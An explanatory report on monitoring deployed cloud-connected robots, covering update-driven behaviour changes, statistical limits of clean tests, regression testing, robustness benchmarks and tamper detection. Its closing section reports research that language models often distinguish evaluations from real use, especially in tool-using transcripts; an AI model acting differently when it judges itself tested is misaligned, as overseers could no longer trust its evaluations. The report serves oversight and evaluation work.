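# Continuous monitoring of deployed AI systems: why one-off checks fail and what oversight of cloud-connected robots requires

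## How a cloud-connected robot works and how it can change after testing

Continuous monitoring of a deployed AI system means repeatedly measuring how the system behaves after people have started to use it. A one-off check is a test, certification or approval done once, usually before sale, on one version of the product. This suits a product that stays the same, such as a kettle. It suits much AI software less well, because the makers keep rewriting the software after the sale and often run the most important part of it on their own servers.

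A cloud-connected robot sends data to servers that its user does not control, or gets updates or decisions from them. If the robot starts to behave worse, it can block a fire exit or knock somebody over. It also carries cameras and microphones into places where people expect privacy.

### The parts and who controls them

A robot's visible parts are its sensors and motors. The G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, has a depth camera, a laser scanner that maps its surroundings in three dimensions, four microphones, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, according to *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a review from CIIRC CTU, a robotics institute at the Czech Technical University in Prague. The buyer owns this hardware and can cover a lens or switch the robot off, but often has little direct control beyond that.

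A robot's on-board computers read its sensors and drive its motors using software called firmware. In humanoids, the firmware usually includes the Linux operating system and "middleware", which passes messages between components. In *SoK*, a review of 89 studies of humanoid security, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) divide the robot into seven layers: the physical body, sensing, data processing, middleware, decision-making, the application that does a particular job, and the interface people use to interact with the robot. They found that security problems cluster where one layer passes data to the next. The manufacturer writes the firmware and normally decides when to release a new version. The robot downloads it over the network, as an over-the-air update, and installs it, often with a restart.

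The robot policy is the learned program that turns sensor readings and instructions into movements. A policy with several billion parameters needs computing hardware that is hard to fit on a robot with tight limits on power and weight (*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, 2026). Designers therefore run part of such a policy in a data centre. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) gives timings for an early system of this kind from Google DeepMind. The large part, in the cloud, responded in under 160 milliseconds. A smaller program on the robot turned the response into motor commands, and the whole loop took about 250 milliseconds.

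A reply from the cloud describes the scene as it was when the camera took the picture. A robot rolling at one metre per second covers 25 centimetres in a quarter of a second, and a full metre if a crowded network stretches the round trip to one second. The program on the robot has to make up for that lag, unless designers avoid it by running the policy entirely on the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a smaller policy that does this, alongside a larger one. The company that trains the policy controls it, whether or not that company makes the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next version on 10 November, only a little over three months after Gemini Robotics 2.

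A remote model is an AI model on a server that the robot calls through a network interface, often to plan a job. Engineers at Boston Dynamics have described using one, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, to direct the company's four-legged robot, Spot, in a house. They gave the model a short list of tools, scripts that each trigger one kind of action: go somewhere, take a picture, identify an object, grasp it, or put it down. They then asked it in writing to put the shoes at the front door on the shoe rack. The model called the tool for taking a picture, located the shoes in the picture, and called the grasping tool. That tool returned a line of text reporting success or the reason for failure, which the model used to choose its next call. Spot's own software handled the walking and gripping, and the model could act only through the listed tools.

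Google ran the model, the engineers wrote the tools and instructions, and Boston Dynamics supplied the firmware. A customer who bought a system like this as a finished product would control very little beyond the request.

Telemetry is the data a robot sends to a server about its state and surroundings. The supplier usually chooses what to collect. Diligent Robotics, a Texas company whose Moxi robots carry supplies and medicines around hospitals, gathers several terabytes a week from its fleet, according to The Robot Report. Owners may not know that their robots are sending data. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) reports that a G1 sent out status data every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. Because monitoring relies on telemetry, the supplier can see how a fleet is doing much better than the owner can.

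Many robots also get help from people. An operator can use a tablet to steer Spot close to an object and mark what to pick up, while the robot works out the details. Google DeepMind now tests whether its planning model requests human help when it is uncertain. Remote operators may work for the owner or the supplier, and a success rate that ignores their interventions overstates what the robot can do alone. A robot that completes 99 of 100 deliveries but needs a person to rescue it ten times is less capable of working alone than one that completes 99 without help.

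### A hypothetical hospital fleet

A hypothetical fleet of 500 delivery robots is spread across a group of hospitals. Each robot works 10 hours and completes 40 tasks a day. The manufacturer sends new firmware every two weeks, and a remote model turns spoken requests, such as "take these samples to the lab", into tasks. All figures for this fleet are also hypothetical.

If the robots work every day, the fleet runs for 5,000 robot-hours and completes 20,000 tasks a day. New firmware replaces the old every two weeks, after 70,000 robot-hours and 280,000 tasks, so the fleet runs 26 versions a year.

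Real fleets are smaller and slower than the invented one, though its design is ordinary. Diligent Robotics (2026) reports on five years of operations at more than 25 hospitals. Its Moxi robots have made more than one million deliveries, a total the invented fleet would reach in 50 days. A Moxi task takes 20 to 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 minutes in the invented fleet. The company began rolling out its newest version in August 2026. This version includes a model that learns from the whole fleet's experience, so a robot in one hospital may start to behave differently because of what happened in another.

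### What monitoring after deployment covers

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) as AI 800-4. It defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation. It defines "monitoring" as any type of measurement, "potentially 'continuous'", including tracking, evaluation and data gathering. The term covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and excludes such things as how widely a technology has spread.

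This definition is so broad that a single field study in one hospital would satisfy it. For a machine that gets new firmware every fortnight, a more useful definition is repeated or continuous measurement for as long as the system is in use.

Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They mainly catalogue unsolved problems rather than set rules, but they also sort monitoring into six categories, which the hospital fleet can illustrate.

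| Category | NIST's question | Example from the hospital fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The share of deliveries that reach the right ward, for each firmware version |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | How long the remote model takes to answer, and how often robots lose their connection in lifts |
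| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | How often nurses have to repeat a request, and whether they can tell why a robot has stopped |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Commands from unknown devices, or firmware that differs from the manufacturer's release |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether camera images of patients stay on a server longer than the law permits |
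| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether nurses across all the hospitals gain time with patients or spend it helping robots |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a slow answer from the remote model is an operational problem, but it is no longer only operational if it causes a robot to stop in a doorway.

Their reasons for measuring after deployment apply even to a system that is never updated. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of what real users do. Many AI models can also give different outputs for the same input, so a robot may handle a request correctly in a test and get the same request wrong the next day, even though nothing has changed. Detecting a real change requires separating it from this variation, and a handful of trials will rarely be enough.

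### Five ways behaviour can change after a passed check

New firmware is the most obvious way a robot can change after testing. An update that fixes a braking fault can also alter how close the robot comes to a bed. The hospital can usually tell from a version number, a restart or a release note that the firmware has been updated, but it will not know how the update changed the robot's behaviour unless somebody repeats the original tests. For the hypothetical fleet, that means 26 rounds of testing a year.

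Freezing the robot's software at the tested version would block security fixes along with all other updates. According to CIIRC CTU's review, using the G1 offline is the surest protection against data leaks, but it disables remote management and some of the AI functions. An owner who modifies the firmware without authorisation loses the warranty.

The remote model can change while the software on the robot stays the same. Google released Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 for developers in September 2025. On 14 April 2026 it released version 1.6 and announced that 1.5 would shut down on 30 April, 16 days later. It released version 2 on 30 July and set 31 August as the end date for 1.6. These were preview versions, which developers expect to be short-lived, but if a robot that relied on version 1.5 had been certified, the certified system could no longer have run after 30 April, seven months after the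 model's release.

A shutdown is hard to miss. Google's *Gemini deprecations* page defines it as turning the model off completely, so a robot that still calls the old model gets no answer. Automatic rerouting is harder to notice because a robot that requests the old model by name still gets answers. Since 8 October 2026, eight weeks after the general-purpose model Gemini 3.7 Flash came out, Google has sent requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. From 15 December it will do the same with Gemini 4 Argon, whose replacement can take longer over complex tasks, according to the notice in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. After such a switch, the robot in the corridor may get its answers later than its designers allowed for.

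Google announces these changes to developers, so the hospital learns of them only if its supplier passes the notice on. Some suppliers present updates that require no customer action as a benefit. Boston Dynamics sells an inspection service in which a Google model reads gauges and spots puddles in images from its Spot robot. It tells customers that it continuously updates the models in the cloud, so they don't need to install software or schedule downtime. The updates may well be improvements, but a customer who tested the service in April has no version number on the robot to show that the test is out of date. To check, the customer would have to put the same images through the service again and compare the answers.

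A supplier can also change the instructions or settings that go with the model without changing the model itself. The engineers who connected Spot to Gemini found that the tool description "take a picture" did not produce the behaviour they wanted. They replaced it with a paragraph telling the model to start with the gripper camera and warning that the front cameras were too low to show anything on a raised surface. They reported that small changes in wording gave noticeably better results. Presumably, a careless edit can make results worse just as easily.

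In the hospital fleet, the supplier might rewrite the sentence about when a robot may enter a patient's room, and all 500 robots would follow the new text from their next task. The change might take effect even sooner, since on 3 December 2026 Google began a public preview of a feature that lets developers replace a model's instructions and tools in the middle of a conversation. Of the five kinds of change, this is probably the hardest for a customer of an honest supplier to notice, because the firmware and the model keep their version numbers and the text is stored on a server the hospital cannot read. The owner would need a record from the supplier of when each set of instructions was in force.

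The hospital can also change after the test. A ward moves to another floor, contractors lay a shinier surface, or winter brings more visitors and trolleys into the corridors. Even though the software is the same, the test no longer reflects the conditions the robot works in. A change over time in a system's inputs or performance is called drift. The hospital can explain this kind of drift more easily than the supplier can, because it knows that it moved the ward. The supplier sees more failed deliveries but may not know why.

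Neither of them necessarily detects the failures that matter most. A robot can log a delivery as complete when it has left the right box with the wrong nurse, and only a person on the ward can correct the entry. Rao and colleagues list the shortage of reliable correct answers among the main barriers to monitoring, because such answers often come late, are expensive or never arrive.

Someone who tampers with a robot may try to keep the owner from noticing. Surve and colleagues call humanoids "perimeter-less" because they work outside secured facilities, where anybody in a hospital corridor, for example, can walk up to one. The same is true of wheeled delivery robots. Possible attacks include altered firmware, false sensor signals and commands from an unauthorised device. In August 2025 the three researchers knew of no major public case of a cyberattack on a humanoid, so the concern was based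 on demonstrated weaknesses rather than recorded harm.

An owner might notice crude tampering, such as a robot that leaves its route, but could miss a careful intruder who keeps the deliveries running and copies the camera feed. Checking the firmware version the robot reports is little help, because altered firmware can report the expected number. The evidence has to come from somewhere the intruder does not control. CIIRC CTU's review advises owners to record a robot's network traffic from its first start-up, list its active services and watch for departures from that baseline. A security chip can also provide attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of the software a computer is running. To use it, the hospital needs a list from the manufacturer of the correct values for each release.

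## Statistical theory: how little a clean test proves

A passed test is weak evidence about rare harm, even if the robot doesn't change afterwards. Suppose the manufacturer of the hospital robots runs one version for 1,000 hours and records no harmful event, such as a robot knocking a patient over. The robot may be very safe, but one that causes harm once every 1,000 hours on average would also pass 37% of such tests. A fleet of those robots running a total of 5,000 hours a day would cause about five harmful events daily.

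### The 3/n bound

Let r be the average number of harmful events per hour and n the number of hours in the test. If we divide the test into a large number, m, of short intervals, the chance of getting through one interval without harm is about 1 − rn/m. The chance of getting through all of them is about (1 − rn/m)^m, which approaches e^(−rn) as the intervals shrink.

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. The usual bound is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

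e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 hours without a harmful event, the upper bound is 0.003 harmful events per hour, or one every 333 hours. Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would have turned up at least one harmful event. The true rate could be anywhere below the bound, including zero.

Robotics researchers often count attempts instead of hours. The exact bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that at typical test sizes the failure rate could still be as high as 13.9% after 20 successes in a row, and 5.8%, or about one attempt in 17, after 50. Fifty attempts is a respectable number by current standards. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a protocol from the robotics group TRI LBM that prescribes 50 runs on real hardware for each task, policy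 and condition.

### What the bound assumes

The formula treats r as constant throughout the test. If the engineers fix a fault after 600 hours, only the remaining 400 hours are evidence about the robot they intend to sell, and the bound rises from 0.003 to 0.0075.

It also treats the hours as independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call this assumption approximate at best for a car's safety software, because successive decisions depend on one another. Robot trials may likewise share an operator or a room. If the 1,000 hours took place in five hospitals, and some feature of the building determines whether the robot is dangerous there, the test contains only five independent trials. Even if the manufacturer picked the five at random, the robot could be dangerous in 45% of hospitals.

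Finally, test conditions have to resemble those of ordinary work. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that the conditions a system was measured in are part of any claim about its safety. If only 20 of the 1,000 test hours took place in crowded corridors, the bound for crowded corridors is 0.15 harmful events per hour. A manufacturer can make a test harder than ordinary work so that the bound is conservative, but the manufacturer then has to show that the test was harder.

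### The hospital fleet

Even if all three assumptions hold, the clean test does not rule out a rate of 0.003 harmful events per hour. The fleet drives 5,000 hours a day, five times as long as the whole test, so that rate would mean 15 harmful events a day.

A hospital group might reasonably want fewer than one harmful event per million hours, which for this fleet would still allow nearly two a year. Showing that the fleet meets this target takes about 3 million hours without a harmful event, or 600 days of work by all 500 robots. If one harmful event occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 950 days.

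If a firmware version causes no harm in two weeks of service, during which the fleet runs for a combined 70,000 hours, we can conclude only that its rate of harm is probably below 43 per million hours. The fleet would need more than 21,000 robots to reach 3 million hours before the next update.

The difficulty is confined to events that are both rare and serious. Frequent failures are much easier to measure. *Physical AI* estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 attempts with each version. The fleet completes 20,000 tasks a day, so it could gather these in a morning, provided someone correctly records which deliveries succeeded.

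### The calculation for self-driving cars

The classic 2016 paper *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. It uses the attempt-counting version of the formula, with each mile as one attempt. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

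This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed to estimate a rate to within 20% and to show that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers.

| Miles needed to show that | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
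| the estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| the rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The bottom row shows how much driving would give an 80% chance of detecting that the cars are 20% safer, assuming they really are. To detect this in deaths, the 100 cars would need about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. They recommended simulation, pilot studies, and rules designed to change as evidence came in, because regulation in a fast-changing field "cannot take a one-shot approach".

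Results since then fit the table well. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's taxis with human driving, according to The Drive, and found 68% fewer crashes, a difference large enough to detect at that mileage. In Austin, the crash rate was slightly higher than for human drivers, which TechSpot attributes to the relatively few miles Waymo had driven there. For deaths, 50 million miles is less than a fifth of the table's minimum. TechSpot also notes that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without both.

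A total this large will often combine miles driven by several software versions. Kalra and Paddock's formula does not address whether one version's miles count as evidence for the next.

### Does each update reset the evidence?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A clean record is evidence about the system that produced it.
2. An update produces a system with its own rate of harm.
3. The old version's hours place no limit on the new version's rate.
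4. The manufacturer replaces each version before it has run long enough to meet the safety target.

If all four are true, no version will ever build up enough operating hours to show that it meets the target, however long the fleet runs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts the main idea, that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. The hospital fleet runs for 70,000 hours between updates, but the target requires 3 million.

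The claim that hours driven before an update place no limit on the failure rate after it is much easier to attack. An update that changes only the colour of the battery icon is no reason to discard two years of clean driving. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues more generally that an update reopens only the parts of an evaluation whose subject, conditions or assumptions it alters. The test tasks, scoring rules and evidence about unchanged parts often remain usable, but claims about a model's outputs need new evidence if the model has changed materially.

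A system's design can strengthen this reply. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that a simple safety subsystem, separate from the learned software, may determine most of a vehicle's accident rate. A hospital robot, for example, might have a bumper switch that cuts power to the wheels. If the switch prevents nearly all injuries and the update doesn't affect it, the injury rate may hardly change even though the robot plans its routes differently.

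For the learned parts, the reply depends on recognising a small change. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this can be done. It compares old and new versions of small, openly available language models, including five updates within the same model family. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions, average accuracy rose in four of the five updates and dropped slightly in the other. Yet in every case, the new version got 25% to 29% of the questions that the old version had answered correctly wrong.

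Sheng and Lu class the move from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 as minor, and it lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. But 277 correct answers became wrong, and about 260 wrong ones became right. Random variation in the output does not explain these changes, because they used a setting that always selects the most probable answer.

These models were weak at the task, and some of the lost answers must have been lucky guesses. On school-level mathematics, four of the five updates made fewer than 9% of the correct answers wrong. A full model release is also a bigger change than a typical fortnightly patch, and none of the tests involved robots. Still, the result undermines the most convenient way to judge whether an update is small, which is to check that the average score is similar or better. A robot that delivers just as many boxes after an update may be failing in different places, possibly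 including the top of a staircase.

So the strict version of the argument is too strong, since some evidence survives some updates. But anyone who wants to reuse that evidence has to know what changed, and a hospital usually cannot know this when the change is in a remote model or its instructions.

### Carrying evidence over with Bayesian methods

Bayesian statistics starts from a stated degree of belief and revises it as data arrive. With so few harmful events, the starting belief strongly affects the answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a conservative form of the method, in which the assessor states only a few defensible beliefs and derives the least favourable conclusion consistent with them.

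Before any road test, an assessor might be 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, which is odds of 9 to 1. To be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles only have to multiply those odds by about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million.

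Now the manufacturer replaces version A, which has driven those 69 million clean miles, with version B. The outcome depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse than A:

- With complete certainty, all of A's miles count and B needs none of its own.
- At 99%, B needs about 19 million clean miles.
- At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as A did.

The last figure is surprisingly high, given that the assessor has a favourable opinion of B and a good record for A. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had a strong prior belief in A's design, but has only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A. An extremely long clean record for A can even increase the miles B needs, because it suggests that A is extraordinarily safe, and B could then be much worse than A without contradicting anything the assessor has seen.

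For the hospital fleet, with a target of one harmful event per million hours and equally optimistic beliefs, the same formula requires about 755,000 clean hours from the original version, which would take 151 days instead of 600. An assessor who was 99% sure that an update had not made the robot worse would still want about 207,000 hours from the new version. That would take 41 days, but the next update arrives after 14. If each update independently has a 1% chance of making the robot worse, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the 26 updates in a year will do so.

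A changed environment may be easier to handle than changed software. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticise the habit of either reusing all old evidence or discarding it. Their example is an unchanged self-driving car moving from winter into summer. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, and support this with a count in which difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. Under their assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of further winter driving levels off. A hospital moving a robot to another ward could similarly count lifts, blind corners and visitors. It has no comparable way to count the dangers in a software update, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave to future work.

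### Regression testing

Engineers have a more direct method, the regression test, in which they run the new version on the tasks the old one passed and look for anything that has become worse. The important choice is what to do when the results are unclear.

One common rule is to release the update unless the test detects harm. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example in which the new version's true score is 0.20 below the old one's, the permitted drop is 0.05, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.10. Under this rule, the worse version is released 56% of the time. A non-inferiority test instead requires the data to show, with 95% confidence, that any drop is within the permitted amount. Under that test, the same version would be released less than 0.1% of the time.

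Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose monitoring medical AI with a test that assumes performance has not fallen beyond a set tolerance until the data show otherwise. This assumption is sensible for an alarm because it limits false alarms. It would be dangerous as a condition for releasing an update, because the fewer cases a manufacturer tests, the more likely a worse update is to pass undetected.

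A non-inferiority test transfers evidence only about the outcome it measures. To cover a harm that occurs once in a million hours, the test would itself need millions of hours of operation. Engineers therefore have to measure something they can observe more often, such as sudden stops or the distance a robot keeps from beds, and assume that it is correlated with injuries. Grading each attempt instead of marking it pass or fail also reduces the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites one such method, which cut a comparison from 80 trials to 18.

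If a new version of the software brakes where the old one kept going, the rest of a replayed recording no longer shows what would have happened. Engineers have to simulate it, and Salako and Muhammad warn that the result then depends on the simulation. They also found that records which note a failure without its type can make software look safer than it is, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The hospital's log should therefore distinguish a robot that stopped for no reason from one that failed to stop for a patient.

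### What the theory leaves open

None of these calculations shows that a robot is dangerous. A perfect robot would also produce a clean 1,000-hour test. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* points out that thin evidence means only that a broad claim lacks support.

The theory also cannot supply the chance that an update makes things worse, which the Bayesian calculation depends on. An assessor could try to estimate this chance from the supplier's history, but the 3/n bound applies there as well. Ruling out a rate of more than one harmful update in 100 takes about 300 consecutive updates, all checked and found harmless. At 26 updates a year, that takes more than 11 years. Assessors have to measure how often real systems change and by how much, which for remote models means asking them the same questions repeatedly.

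## Laboratory experiments: how performance shifts when conditions differ from the test

The 3/n bound is reliable only to the extent that the test resembles ordinary work. Researchers can measure how much this matters by rerunning an unchanged robot policy with one condition altered. Some of these changes cut success rates from nearly 100% on the standard test to nearly zero.

Most of these experiments start from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Vision-language-action models control the arm, turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. They learn the tasks from recorded demonstrations, and the better ones score above 95%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, argue that these scores are inflated because the test repeats the training tasks. The instructions,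 objects and backgrounds stay the same, and only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see.

### One change at a time

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten openly available models, varying seven features of the LIBERO tasks separately. The test has 10,030 task variants, according to *DIVA* (2026), which later used it. The rules forbid training a policy on any of these variants. The table gives success rates for three of the ten models. All three scored above 94% on the original tasks.

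| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Position, angle or field of view of the outside camera | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Blur and other image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
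| Objects added or moved | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

Across all ten models, moving the camera lowered performance by an average of 62 percentage points and changing the arm's starting pose lowered it by 60, while new background textures lowered it by 23. Fei and colleagues describe these changes in conditions as modest. In a hospital, a passing trolley might knock a robot's camera out of line, and the robot would still be running the firmware version that passed the test.

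Part of the difference between models comes from hardware. OpenVLA-OFT has a camera on the arm's wrist and another that views the scene from outside. A version with only the outside camera succeeded 17% of the time after that camera was moved, compared with 60% for the version with both. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. With both views blacked out, they almost never succeeded. A hospital choosing between two robots with the same test score might learn more by asking where each robot's cameras are mounted.

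### Passing for the wrong reason

Rewriting the instruction lowered success rates by 25 points on average, less than any other change except changing the background. To test whether this was because the policies understand language well, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. They then changed the goal, so that a policy trained to pick up the alphabet soup had to pick up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell nearly to zero, and the arm still tended to reach for the soup.

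Zhou and colleagues saw similar behaviour when an arm given a string of random letters as its instruction still put the salad dressing in the basket. When they removed the bottle, the arm reached for its usual place and grasped the air. They also gradually moved objects away from their usual positions. Two of the three policies they tested, OpenVLA and π0, failed every time once the distance passed 0.2 units in the simulator, and the newer π0.5 failed every time beyond about 0.4. A policy that could put a bowl on the stove, and could turn the stove on, failed when given both tasks in one instruction.

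A policy that ignores its instructions will pass any test that only rewords them. Somebody who looked only at the wording results would have wrongly concluded that the policy followed its instructions. A hospital robot's acceptance test could mislead in the same way if every delivery went to the laboratory, because the robot might have learned to go there whatever the nurse said.

### Newer policies

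The ten models were those available in 2025. Researchers have since tried to improve performance on LIBERO-Plus, with uneven progress. The best of the ten succeeded half the time when the starting pose changed. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds in 96.2% of attempts under that condition, but in only 60.9% when the camera moves and 58.4% when the objects do. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports the opposite order for its own policy: 82.1% with rearranged objects, 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% with a new starting pose.

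*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the most uneven result. Its policy's score does not fall when instructions are reworded, and falls only 0.5 points with image noise and 1.6 points with changed lighting. When the camera moves, the score drops from 88.6% to 9.8%.

Suppose a supplier replaced OpenVLA-OFT with the ΔWAM policy in a routine update. The score on the original tasks would rise from 97.1% to 98.2%, and success from a new starting pose would rise from 37% to 96%. Success with rearranged objects would fall from 77% to 58%. Sheng and Lu found the same pattern in language models, whose average scores improved even though many answers that had been correct became wrong. Different teams ran the two policies, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but a 19-point gap is hard to explain by that alone.

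*LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark from November, measures how much each policy's score changes from its score on the unaltered tasks. This makes drops easier to see, but it can mislead without the absolute score, because a mediocre policy that never gets worse will look robust.

All these results come from simulated robot arms, and most of the policies were trained on a narrow set of demonstrations. Companies that sell robots can train on much more varied data, so their products probably tolerate more changes in conditions. But a buyer cannot tell from one headline score which changes a product tolerates.

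### General-purpose models driving robots

The remote model that directed Spot around a house was a general-purpose model choosing from a short list of tools. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gave such models much more to do. Each model operated a simulated G1 humanoid, which has 29 joints, a camera in its head and three fingers on each hand, in ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, the model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes that differed from practice in room, lighting, layout and details such as the melody to play on a toy piano.

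OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time on the toy piano, the abacus and a task that involved fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, but in 31 of 70 episodes on the other seven tasks. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

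Scores like these measure the model and its supporting software together. In earlier experiments, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news article, describes a simulated contest in which researchers removed parts of the supporting software one by one. Removing feedback on movement errors cut success at following instructions from 90% to 80% and lengthened the average run from 33 minutes to 58. The system put blocks into a box in all four layouts tried when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two when it didn't. In the two failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same movement.

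Four layouts are very few. But a supplier could shorten such a record to save money without changing the model or the firmware. The same article calls poor image quality a fatal weakness of all four models in the contest, based on drops of 0.20 to 0.77 points. It doesn't give the scale. If it is the same 100-point scale used for the overall scores, the drops are trivial.

The figures will also go out of date quickly. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, tracks five benchmarks. In August, the best policy succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on 25% of the tasks. By November, the best policy did so on 43%, still less than half. Nine of Playground's ten highest-ranked policies came out in those three months. A buyer who tested the leading policy in August would have results for a policy that no longer leads.

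### Why 96% in a factory and 61 in 100 in a simulation do not conflict

In the same month, Google DeepMind reported a 96% success rate for humanoid robots running Gemini Robotics 2.5. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), Apollo 2 robots from the American company Apptronik picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into set containers on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany.

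The 96% comes from one job, done with one kind of part by a policy built for moving robots, while the 61% comes from ten jobs, done in rooms it had not seen by a language model with five practice attempts. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model markedly and that performance dropped only a little on the real line. That is good evidence that a team can keep the drop small when it knows where the robot will work and trains for that place, but it is of rather little use to a hospital with many wards.

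DeepMind's own figures vary just as widely from task to task, so a headline success rate depends on which task is chosen. For Gemini Robotics 2.5, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox lid, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. For the previous version, humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives 92% for unscrewing a light bulb and 36% for screwing one in. The same version picked things up from a shelf 76% of the time and from the floor 46% of the time.

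DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials in the factories, as 宋 notes. If the 96% came from 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. If it came from 960 in 1,000, the true rate is unlikely to be below about 94%. Even a true rate of 96% would mean 800 failures a day for the hypothetical hospital fleet, which attempts 20,000 deliveries a day. Most of those failures would be a nuisance, but the success rate can't be used to tell how many would be dangerous.

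### Models that can tell a test from real use

In all the experiments so far, the policy reacted badly to changed conditions. A language model can also react to being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the first as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. The models were better at this when the transcript showed an AI system using tools to carry out a task than when it showed ordinary chat, and a robot's planning model also uses tools. The models in the study are now more than a year old.

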